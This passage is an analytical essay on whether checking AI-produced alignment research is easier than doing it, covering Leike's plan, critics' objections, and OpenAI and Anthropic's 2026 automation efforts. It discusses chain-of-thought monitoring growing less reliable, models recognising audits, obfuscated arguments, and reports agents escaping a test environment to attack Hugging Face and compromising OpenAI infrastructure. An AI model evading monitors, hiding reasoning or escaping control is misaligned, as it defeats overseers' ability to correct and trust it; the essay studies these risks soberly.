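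Saunders and colleagues sounded less reassured than Leike about the discriminator-critique gap they had measured. They wrote that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in a critique. The gap also varied by task. Models were better at detecting bad summaries and wrong solutions to logical formulas than at explaining what was wrong with them, but the reverse was true for addition and reading comprehension.

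A similar problem shows up in more recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven of them on requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. In about 27% of the cases where a model identified the fault in its reasoning, it did not mention the fault in its final answer. For one group of errors, the figure was 73%. These requests are very different from alignment research, but the result is some evidence that the gap is not limited to early models.

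Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team tested AI critics more realistically in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

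The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, although the programs were usually short. A good programmer could probably have written some of them in that time, so checking may not have saved much work here.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, people who read its criticism found a substantial problem 24% of the time. In a separate check without the criticisms, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference must come from CriticGPT picking out suspicious answers, but that is useful when there is too much work for people to read.

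Finding more bugs is useful only if it leads people to better verdicts, and the evidence for that is weaker. In a July talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described another experiment from his time at OpenAI. People judged whether programs were correct without running them or writing tests, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the results of real tests. People did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would give a clearer answer. The uncertainty is unfortunate because the setup is close to one of the exceptions he had named in 2022.

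The talk also included evidence that training affects how easy work is to check. Researchers trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling whether the solutions were right. The researchers then also rewarded the model for convincing a small checking model, while another model tried to get wrong solutions past the same checker. This time people became faster and more accurate at checking, but the model fell well short of the problem-solving ability it could have reached. Developers who want research that people can check may therefore have to accept a less capable researcher, as Leike had said they might.

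He repeated in this talk that evaluation is easier than generation, particularly for alignment research. He also said that determining what counts as correct alignment research is really difficult.

### Flying blind

Leike was at first reluctant to rely on generalisation because he considered checking important. In the 2022 essay he warned that developers who stopped evaluating what their systems did would be "flying blind" and might not notice that generalisation had failed until far too late.

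He did accept a limited form of it. People could check a random sample of a system's work, during training and after release, and a reward model could learn from their judgements to score the rest. A random sample represents the unchecked work. If people check 300 randomly chosen experiments and find no serious flaw, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the experiments contain a serious flaw they would have noticed. A larger sample would lower that 1%, but would not reveal flaws they can't recognise.

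By the summer of 2023 he was more open to generalisation. He suggested to Filan that developers could train one model with AI-assisted evaluation and another through generalisation from easier tasks, then have the two check each other's answers. If the models disagreed, at least one had to be wrong, but agreement wouldn't prove them right, because both might have picked up the same mistake from the people who trained them.

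## What did early critics say was wrong with this assumption?

Leike's case for the verification premise began with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people conclude too much from this example. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it shows only that checking is easier than doing when checking is already easy.

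### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample comes from outside NP. A program halts if it eventually stops. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose someone had a procedure that correctly predicted whether any program would halt on a given input. They could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and predicts whether that program would halt if given its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the prediction is "halts" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Given its own text, it halts exactly when the procedure predicts that it won't, so the procedure is wrong about at least one program.

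The task in this example is trivial to do but impossible to check, at least for a checker who must handle every program. Several commenters rejected that condition. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches may struggle to measure it, but they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. They can reject it because they can't tell whether it will ever stop.

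Another commenter pointed out that judging one program is a much smaller task than writing a procedure that judges every program. People who oversee an AI system only have to judge the work in front of them. They can also limit what they accept. Many websites, for example, don't let users post HTML, the code that web pages use, because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML. These sites accept a simpler format instead, which can do less damage.

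Wentworth answered that the main difficulty comes from adversaries. Someone who wants to fool the checker will look for a program that obviously seems to halt but doesn't, rather than submit a doubtful case that the checker would send back. He also thought that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That may be enough during training, where occasional penalties can discourage bad work, but not for deciding whether to deploy a successor, because one missed problem could do serious harm.

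Christiano agreed that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but he thought that confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone has pointed it out, and that AI systems could do the searching. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is hard to confirm even then. The entries he had seen from a contest for deceptive programs were fairly easy for laypeople to recognise after an explanation.

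Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so the lack of them is weak evidence. Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they can also settle an argument by carrying out the attack. This is a good answer for software, but nobody can safely settle an argument about a much more capable model this way.

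The halting problem is therefore little evidence of how hard alignment research is to check. But it shows that checking is not always easier than doing, so defenders of the assumption need evidence about alignment research specifically. The replies also have drawbacks. A checker who sends back everything that is hard to check will receive only solutions that are easy to check, and some problems may not have any. And as one commenter noted, an AI system that points out flaws doesn't give people a reason to believe that none are left. Even after people fix every flaw it reports, there could be others that it can't find or doesn't report.

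### Judging a refrigerator

Wentworth's broader objection is that people who don't understand a problem can't tell good outsourced work from bad. He made this argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), where a "delta" is a small difference in belief that explains most of the disagreement between two people. Wentworth thinks solutions usually aren't easy to verify, and his best guess was that Christiano thinks they generally are.

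He gave the example of things in his house, including his refrigerator, keyboard and chair. He expects that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because he didn't know to look for these faults when he bought the products, the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. For instance, a desk and screen may hold someone's neck at a slightly awkward angle. The person adjusts without noticing, and hours later doesn't know why their neck hurts.

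Wentworth expects outsourced alignment research to be bad in similar ways. People would get the properties they know how to check, but not all the ones they need. Formal methods don't obviously help. To prove that a large piece of code from a contractor does what the customer wants, someone must first state what the customer wants in a formal language. Wentworth thinks this takes at least as much work as writing the code, and the customer may not understand their own wishes well enough to state them at all.

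In the comments he applied this to choosing a refrigerator. He could not write a formula that is true only if a particular refrigerator is the best one for him according to his long-term values. A supposed proof that it was the best wouldn't help him either, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Another commenter replied that this has little to do with NP or with how much computing power a problem requires. Choosing a refrigerator isn't a formally defined problem, and neither are most fuzzy tasks in alignment research.

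Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the premise is that checking is *easier* than doing, not that it is easy. He said he didn't care much whether his refrigerator had faults he had failed to notice, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Shah is right about the comparison. Hardly anyone could build a refrigerator as good as the one they bought, so delegation clearly works well for shoppers. But a developer can't determine from the comparison alone whether a safety assessment is sound. If a task is nearly impossible to do and very hard to check, checking is easier, but people will still make mistakes at it.

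Shah had another argument for delegating. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must align systems four times as smart. If they have failed to align the first systems, more research by people alone probably won't change much. If they have succeeded, using those systems improves their chances. This seems right if people cannot delay the more capable systems. If they can, they could also use the time to find out whether they had aligned the first ones.

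Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's at the Alignment Research Center, said the post misdescribed Christiano, who he said thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Christiano didn't reply himself. Xu also thought Wentworth had shown only that some properties are hard to verify, when his conclusion required that most of the important ones are. Wentworth answered that one hard-to-verify property is enough if people's survival depends on it. His candidates included whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations as people's does.

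Xu replied that deception comes in many forms, some of which people can detect. Finding the simpler forms would show developers that their training tends to produce deceptive systems, and they could then stop or change that training. But if developers just keep training a system until they stop finding deception, they may remove the forms they can detect and leave the others.

Faults in research can also take a long time to appear. One commenter, an engineer with 45 years of experience, listed inventions that looked good until people had developed and sold them, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Another commenter thought much of alignment might consist of proofs, which people could check immediately. The engineer hoped so but doubted it. Carlsmith also separates the conceptual part of alignment research from the rest, and hopes that automating the rest first will help people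 automate the conceptual part safely.

Wentworth thought there was a significant probability that AI would successfully do most alignment work, though he didn't expect this to be the usual result. A commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether answers are usually easy to verify. This disagreement is some evidence for Wentworth's view, since the people involved know the subject well and haven't settled it after years of argument.

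### Flaws that nobody can find

In his reply about software, Christiano assumed that an assistant can point to a flaw and a person can then confirm it. This fails in the obfuscated arguments problem, where someone makes a long argument for a false conclusion and even a capable, honest opponent can't find the wrong step.

The example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* is a debate about whether a large number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. If one AI system claims that the number is prime, its opponent has to produce a divisor to refute the claim directly, which can be extremely difficult for a number with hundreds of digits. Yet the opponent may know that the claim is false without having found a divisor. For any odd prime N, 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 isn't prime but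 doesn't reveal its divisors, 7 and 13.

Now suppose the dishonest system splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. If exactly one of these claims is false, the honest system can detect that there is an error but can't locate it. A judge with time to check 20 ranges at random would have a 2% chance of finding it.

Leike replied that people can learn how the remainder test works and accept its result as sufficient evidence, so nobody has to find the divisor. This resolves the prime number example, but he conceded that in other cases an AI system might have a reliable "intuition" that it can't explain or support.

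Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people know too little to check its answers. For example, if the drug-designing system in Leike's essay predicts a side effect that would appear too slowly for any trial to catch, people can't tell whether it is reporting that prediction honestly.

Here too, Leike would discard work that comes without evidence. If a program relies on an AI system's unsupported belief that a certain number is prime, an assistant can point out the lack of evidence, and people would then throw the program out whether the belief was correct or the system was trying to slip in a bug. They would have to run slower code or do the task themselves, although their system could have done it better. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and Leike thought automated alignment research could tolerate a fairly large one. He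 also hoped researchers might learn to read what a model believes directly from its internal states.

This rule works better for unsupported intuitions than for obfuscated arguments. When a program comes with no evidence, an assistant can see that it's missing, but an obfuscated argument seems to supply evidence at every step. To be safe, people would have to discard every argument they couldn't check in full, including sound ones, and nobody knows how much useful alignment research that would rule out.

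Leike and Christiano discussed how much this problem matters in practice in July 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes their exchange in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023). Leike didn't understand why the problem had made so many people more pessimistic. He had never expected debate and similar methods to work at every level of capability, and he didn't think the problem would be a big obstacle to alignment research for a while. Christiano thought it was a large part of why debate probably wouldn't work indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but he agreed there was little sign yet of a practical problem for systems modestly smarter than people.

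Christiano also explained why the tax might grow. If people approve only actions whose reasons they understand, they can't benefit from information the system has and they lack. If they judge the system by results instead, it might get the best score by taking control of the sensors or computers that produce the score. Mowshowitz observed that organisations already limit human staff to actions others understand, and that they plausibly lose most of the potential productivity of many of their most capable people as a result.

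### Decisive outputs and small steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the assumption more completely in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that a powerful AI system searches through options that people would never consider, and that its outputs affect a world that people only partly understand. In his view, people therefore can't tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. He concluded that there is no output that people could check and then safely use to save the world.

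Leike's plan is meant to avoid needing such an output by moving in small steps. In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, Leike compared the plan to building the first compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers wrote a minimal compiler by hand and used it to build a better one. He added that if even the smartest people can't work out how to align a much smarter system, no plan that relies on people will work.

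Small steps make each piece of research easier to check. But each round still ends with a decision about whether to use the next system, and in later rounds that decision could have the kind of consequences Yudkowsky had in mind. A compiler is also much easier to check than a safety assessment, because a programmer can test it on programs whose correct output is known.

After OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, Yudkowsky asked Leike how he would tell if the team was failing or moving too slowly. Leike said the team would measure progress on parts of its research, see how well it could align GPT-5, and monitor how quickly the technology developed. Mowshowitz objected that a method may work on GPT-5 only because GPT-5 isn't capable enough to get around it. Leike replied that any method for aligning an automated researcher has to start working on some weaker system first. Both points seem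 right, so a method would need to work on weaker systems but may still fail on more capable ones.

Mowshowitz praised the team's goal and the resources OpenAI had promised, but was deeply skeptical of the plan. He compared using one system to align the next to a game of telephone, in which errors build up as a message passes from person to person. Leike answered that if system B invents a technique and people use it to train system C, people are still the ones aligning C. They could even use the technique to retrain B. With this approach, B's flaws don't pass directly to C, but a flaw in the technique can, so people still have to judge the technique correctly.

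Several of Mowshowitz's other criticisms concerned Leike's evidence that checking is easier:

- Leike had compared the 1,000 hours it takes to write a paper with the few hours it takes to review one. Mowshowitz replied that painting a house takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, but most of the 20 hours went into painting and had nothing to do with choosing a colour. Much of the work on a paper is also routine. AI could still save people that routine work, but the ratio doesn't show that judging research takes less insight than having the ideas.
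- He thought 77% agreement between conference committees was terrible, because whenever two committees disagree at least one of them is wrong. He put the share of wrong evaluations at one in eight or more. The minimum is actually half of 23%, or about one in nine, and for a borderline paper there may be no right answer.
- He argued that the average case matters less than the hard ones. If checking is easy 99% of the time, the other 1% is where he would expect to find deception.

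The last of these is the most serious for the plan. Leike's examples mostly show that people can judge ordinary work, and he had said that work designed to fool the checker was an exception.

Mowshowitz also worried that developers who searched a model for problems and trained them away would remove only the problems their search could find. Leike replied that this depends on how much the developers learn from each search. If they train a new model every day and keep whatever settings improve the test results, they are in effect training the model to pass. If they can submit only one model a week for a pass-or-fail verdict, they learn at most one bit a week, or 52 bits a year, which gives them little to tune the models with. Limiting submissions is sensible, but it doesn't help against a model that recognises the test on its own.

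Mowshowitz bet against the team on the play-money market that Filan mentioned. He said he was largely betting that the team could avoid fooling itself, and also that the problem was too hard to solve within four years. He was more worried that the project would fail while OpenAI believed it had succeeded.

### Faster progress on everything else

Critics also objected that automating alignment research would speed up the work of making AI more capable. This would be a problem even if alignment research were easy to check.

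Leike replied that other researchers would automate machine learning as soon as they could, whatever alignment teams did. He said developers could then move chips from capabilities to alignment whenever their safety methods were inadequate. He thought it would be much easier to ask for more chips than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about. Developers could also use AI mainly for tasks that help alignment more than capabilities, such as clarifying basic concepts or choosing better projects. But he said choosing projects was probably the task he would least like to entrust to a model that might not be aligned.

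Another possible reply is that progress in AI has come mainly from more computing power, so faster research would matter less. Leike cited past trends in which the computing power used doubled every 3.4 months (about 11.5 times a year), while efficiency doubled every 16 months (about 1.7 times a year). He gave this reply little weight because the trend might not continue and researchers might still discover a better design.

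Mowshowitz considered the claim that automation would happen anyway a reason for pessimism. He also doubted that developers would move enough chips to alignment, because the first company to build very capable AI would get most of the benefit but bear only a small part of the harm if that AI killed everyone. Self-interest would therefore lead it to spend far too little on alignment. Leike replied that his team wasn't trying to make AI better at research. This answers the charge that the team itself would speed things up, but not the worry about chips. Reports that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips support Mowshowitz on this point.

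### Which version of the premise is at stake?

Critics objected to different versions of the assumption. The weakest version is that checking research takes fewer hours than doing it. A stronger version is that the checker will catch the errors that matter. The strongest is that the checker will catch them even when the producer has learned to win approval or is more capable than the checker.

| Objection | Version it mainly attacks | Reason |
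|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | None directly; with an adversary, the strongest | It refutes a general law, and an adversary can avoid the cases a checker would send back |
| Outsourcing and refrigerators | Catching the errors that matter | The buyer doesn't know what to look for |
| Obfuscated arguments | The strongest | An honest assistant may know that there is an error and be unable to locate it |
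| Latent knowledge | The strongest | The system can predict consequences that people can't check |
| Decisive outputs | The strongest | People can't foresee what a much more capable system's output will do |
| Painting a house | None directly | It weakens Leike's evidence, though AI can still save the hours |
| The hard 1% | The strongest | Deception is most likely where checking is weak |
| Faster capabilities research | None | It concerns the use of AI researchers, although faster progress also leaves less time for checking |

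The weakest version mostly withstands the criticism, but discarding work that people can't check would reduce the hours saved. Several of the objections to the strongest version would be much weaker if developers could show that their AI researcher was honest. Wentworth's outsourcing objection would remain, because an honest researcher can still make a mistake that neither it nor the reviewer knows to look for.

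## What do OpenAI and Anthropic plan now, and who checks the work?

AI agents now do much of the daily research work at OpenAI and Anthropic, although nobody can reliably show that the agents are honest. Both companies still plan to use such agents for alignment research. Their ideas about checking the results have changed since 2022, and they now rely on somewhat different checks.

### OpenAI's research intern

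In October 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met the first target. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

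This is later than Leike's 2023 goal, which was to have an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by the summer of 2026. The goal is also broader now. OpenAI is building a system for AI research in general, which it argues "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is probably true, since the two jobs need similar skills, but it's unclear how much of the system's time will go to alignment. Unlike the 2023 announcement, the September 2026 report doesn't set aside a share of computing power for alignment.

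For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a classification from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of their output. The agents have mostly taken over the implementation work that Leike, in 2023, expected the industry to automate anyway, while people still make the decisions he wanted to automate.

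OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks when it was uncertain whether the agent had succeeded, so the results mostly describe tasks with clear outcomes. They are little evidence about work such as deciding what an honesty test implies for a future model.

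In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

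How useful a 46% success rate is depends on how quickly people can tell the successes from the failures. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in total. If each check takes 15 minutes, people spend 25 hours checking and 162 hours redoing the 54 failures, for a total of 187 hours. If each check takes two hours, the total rises to 362 hours, more than if people had done all the tasks themselves. At this success rate, delegation saves time only if checking a task takes less than 46% as long as doing it, even assuming that the checks catch every failure.

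Researchers also have much more to check. According to the November report, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. If reviewing an agent's work took a tenth as long as the agent had run, each researcher would spend about four and a half hours a day on it. This is only a rough illustration, because running time doesn't measure useful output. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement. The sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came from people. But interviewees said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

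Errors can get through even where checking is relatively easy. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. It's encouraging that the error was found within a day, but it had still got past whatever checks OpenAI made before publication, and few fields have results as easy to check as those in mathematics.

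### Monitoring the researcher

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on the same day as the September report. He put navigating the next period of AI progress first among the company's priorities. OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem, and find ways for people to stay involved. Pachocki treated checking research as one of the main difficulties, and didn't argue that it is easier than doing the research.

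This is partly because of what he wants to check. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI system tries to do what people ask of it, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to principles such as honesty when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long term. It also seems much harder to test, because a system might behave well only in situations like those its developers anticipated, or only when it believes people are watching.

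He described two ways of training for alignment and considers both fragile. In the first, an AI judge compares a model's behaviour with written principles while the model learns to achieve goals, and the model gets rewards for behaving well. This often works, but the model may behave badly in situations the training didn't cover. For example, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They followed a rule against manipulating people, but clearly violated the spirit of their training in other ways.

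The second way is to use training data to give the model a generally well-meaning character. Pachocki warned that enough further training on very hard goals can teach such a model to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. An automated researcher would presumably need a lot of training on hard goals.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when good behaviour will carry over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts people will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks being able to test alignment methods is arguably even more important for now than the methods themselves.

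OpenAI's main hope for this is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. During training, OpenAI rewards the model for its results and tries not to train the reasoning directly. If developers also rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model could learn to hide bad intentions. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure.

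For automated alignment research, this would let reviewers read why an agent chose one test over another, or why it dropped an awkward result, which a finished paper doesn't show. Carlsmith's manager needed some reason to think an employee was honest, and a readable record of the employee's thoughts would be a very good one. It would help much less with mistakes that the agent itself didn't notice.

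OpenAI's evaluations show that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to train many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with tools that read a model's internal activity. He expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit overall AI progress.

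So OpenAI is preparing to hand over more research to AI systems while its main way of checking those systems gets weaker. Pachocki accepts that this may require slowing down. He wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist.

His strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the answer to the dangers of powerful AI would be more powerful AI. I think a version of this objection applies more directly to automated alignment research, where developers would need a trustworthy AI researcher to learn how to make AI trustworthy.

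The plan's usual answer is to begin with a system weak enough for people to align with the methods they already have.

Zvi Mowshowitz reads Jakub Pachocki's essay as ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), he observes that, as a research direction, they look very similar to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. Pachocki would partly agree. He wrote that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole, citing RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring as examples. If that continues, it will be hard to automate alignment research without also speeding up the capabilities research that makes alignment urgent.

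OpenAI has shown some willingness to slow down. After discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. The chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. Leike had hoped that developers could move chips to alignment whenever their safety methods were inadequate. This episode suggests that restricting one model won't move chips to alignment unless someone also decides where the chips should go.

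### Leike's narrower claim

Anthropic's researchers have discussed a similar plan since at least September 2024, when Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher there, posted *The Checklist*. It set out what a developer like Anthropic would need to do for superhuman AI to go well. He titled the middle phase "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". Before that phase, developers would need to have largely solved alignment for the first systems able to do such work, but not for superintelligence.

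Leike's goal in *Alignment is not solved* was similarly limited. He wanted a model that was as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusted more than itself to do it well. He thought aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but reasoned that if people could work out how to do it, so could a human-level automated researcher.

He believed such a researcher was in sight. During 2025, Anthropic's model Claude took over almost all research coding, most transcript reading, and many standard experiments. Starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7, it also passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview. In an informal poll in late 2025, the team's managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. In OpenAI's later survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team for three months of access to the best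 agents. The questions differed, but both answers suggest that researchers find the tools well worth the time they spend checking the output.

Leike argues that people can check an automated researcher, starting with work that can be scored. Researchers can measure progress on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation with performance gap recovered (PGR), and Anthropic has since tried automated researchers on a problem with such a score. Researchers can also use automated auditing to measure the alignment of released models. For control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, they can have AI systems attack the safeguards. Elsewhere, Leike suggested writing a list of criteria, letting the automated researchers optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to cheat.

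He also argued that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level researcher does, because alignment research is their own field. This argument is more convincing for a single experiment than for the output of thousands of agents, and he didn't discuss how much of that output people would have time to read.

Fuzzy tasks are the hardest part of the case. Leike called automated alignment research itself a hard fuzzy task, and said his team had made little progress on such tasks even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. The team didn't really know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve.

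He thought the plan could still work. Developers could train models on examples of good research taste, or make up for weak judgement by letting models try many ideas, keeping the interesting findings, and asking models to replicate those many times.

This would work if bad ideas passed the test only by luck. Suppose automated researchers try 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and their test passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. The first round leaves about 60 ideas, about 50 of them bad. A second round leaves two or three bad ideas, and a third probably leaves none. But if bad ideas pass because of a fault in the test, such as a file name that gives away the test's purpose, they will pass every time. One reader of Leike's essay raised a similar worry, that closely related models would make the same errors of judgement.

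The 2026 essay relies on usable scores and on experts' ability to follow work at their own level, rather than on Leike's general principle from 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation. These claims are easier to defend than Leike's principle, but they cover fewer cases.

Leike's attitude to trust has also changed. In 2022 he wanted people to distrust the system's work, but by 2026 he hoped for a system that his team would trust more than they trust themselves. How developers decide whether a system deserves this trust therefore matters a lot, but the essay doesn't say how good the evidence would have to be.

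Automated auditing is Anthropic's best measure of alignment, although Leike called it very imperfect. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still two months later. These results would mean little if the models had learned to recognise the audits. Leike's team found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. Afterwards the model recognised them less often and behaved better. If recognising tests had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, the model should have behaved worse. This is decent evidence that the improvement was real, though removing the data may also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

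Leike said these methods work partly because people can still read and understand what models write. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Hill-climbing means making whatever changes raise the score. He considers this an unsolved problem, and the one he hopes to hand to the automated researcher.

His colleague Evan Hubinger was more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post from November 2025, Hubinger also thought current models were mostly well aligned. But he thought developers had barely encountered the hard parts of the problem, such as overseeing systems smarter than themselves. He was especially concerned that reinforcement learning on long tasks could favour models that seek power.

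Leike and Hubinger agree about a good deal, since Leike also wrote that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Leike's optimism depends on getting a trustworthy automated researcher before alignment becomes hard. Hubinger's concern about long tasks is a reason to doubt that this will happen in time. A research project is a long task, so the training that makes a model good at research may also be the training most likely to make it misaligned.

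### A head start for alignment?

Leike warned that once AI does much of the research, it might improve so quickly that people would have little time to work out how to align superintelligence. There is some evidence that AI is starting to do much of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. By "led", Anthropic means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

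The Rundown AI also describes an assessment by METR, an outside evaluator, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. It is also unclear whether less clearly defined research has sped up as much.

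Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including audits, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Depending on how lawmakers wrote them, such limits could also slow the plan to automate alignment research, because each AI researcher in that plan helps produce a more capable one.

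Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

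As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is the measure closest to a head start for alignment research. If alignment researchers can use the model during those two weeks, they will have better AI help than capabilities researchers. The idea is sensible, but two weeks is very short for research that has to establish whether the next model is safe.

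In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but thought it didn't go nearly far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which it calls "nebulous".

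"Nebulous" seems a fair description of OpenAI's public plan, which gives a date for the automated researcher but few details of how people would judge its alignment research. Leike's account is more specific about methods but gives no date and no standard for deciding when the researcher is trustworthy enough.

| Company | What AI takes over | What does the checking | What remains unsolved, by its own account |
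|---|---|---|---|
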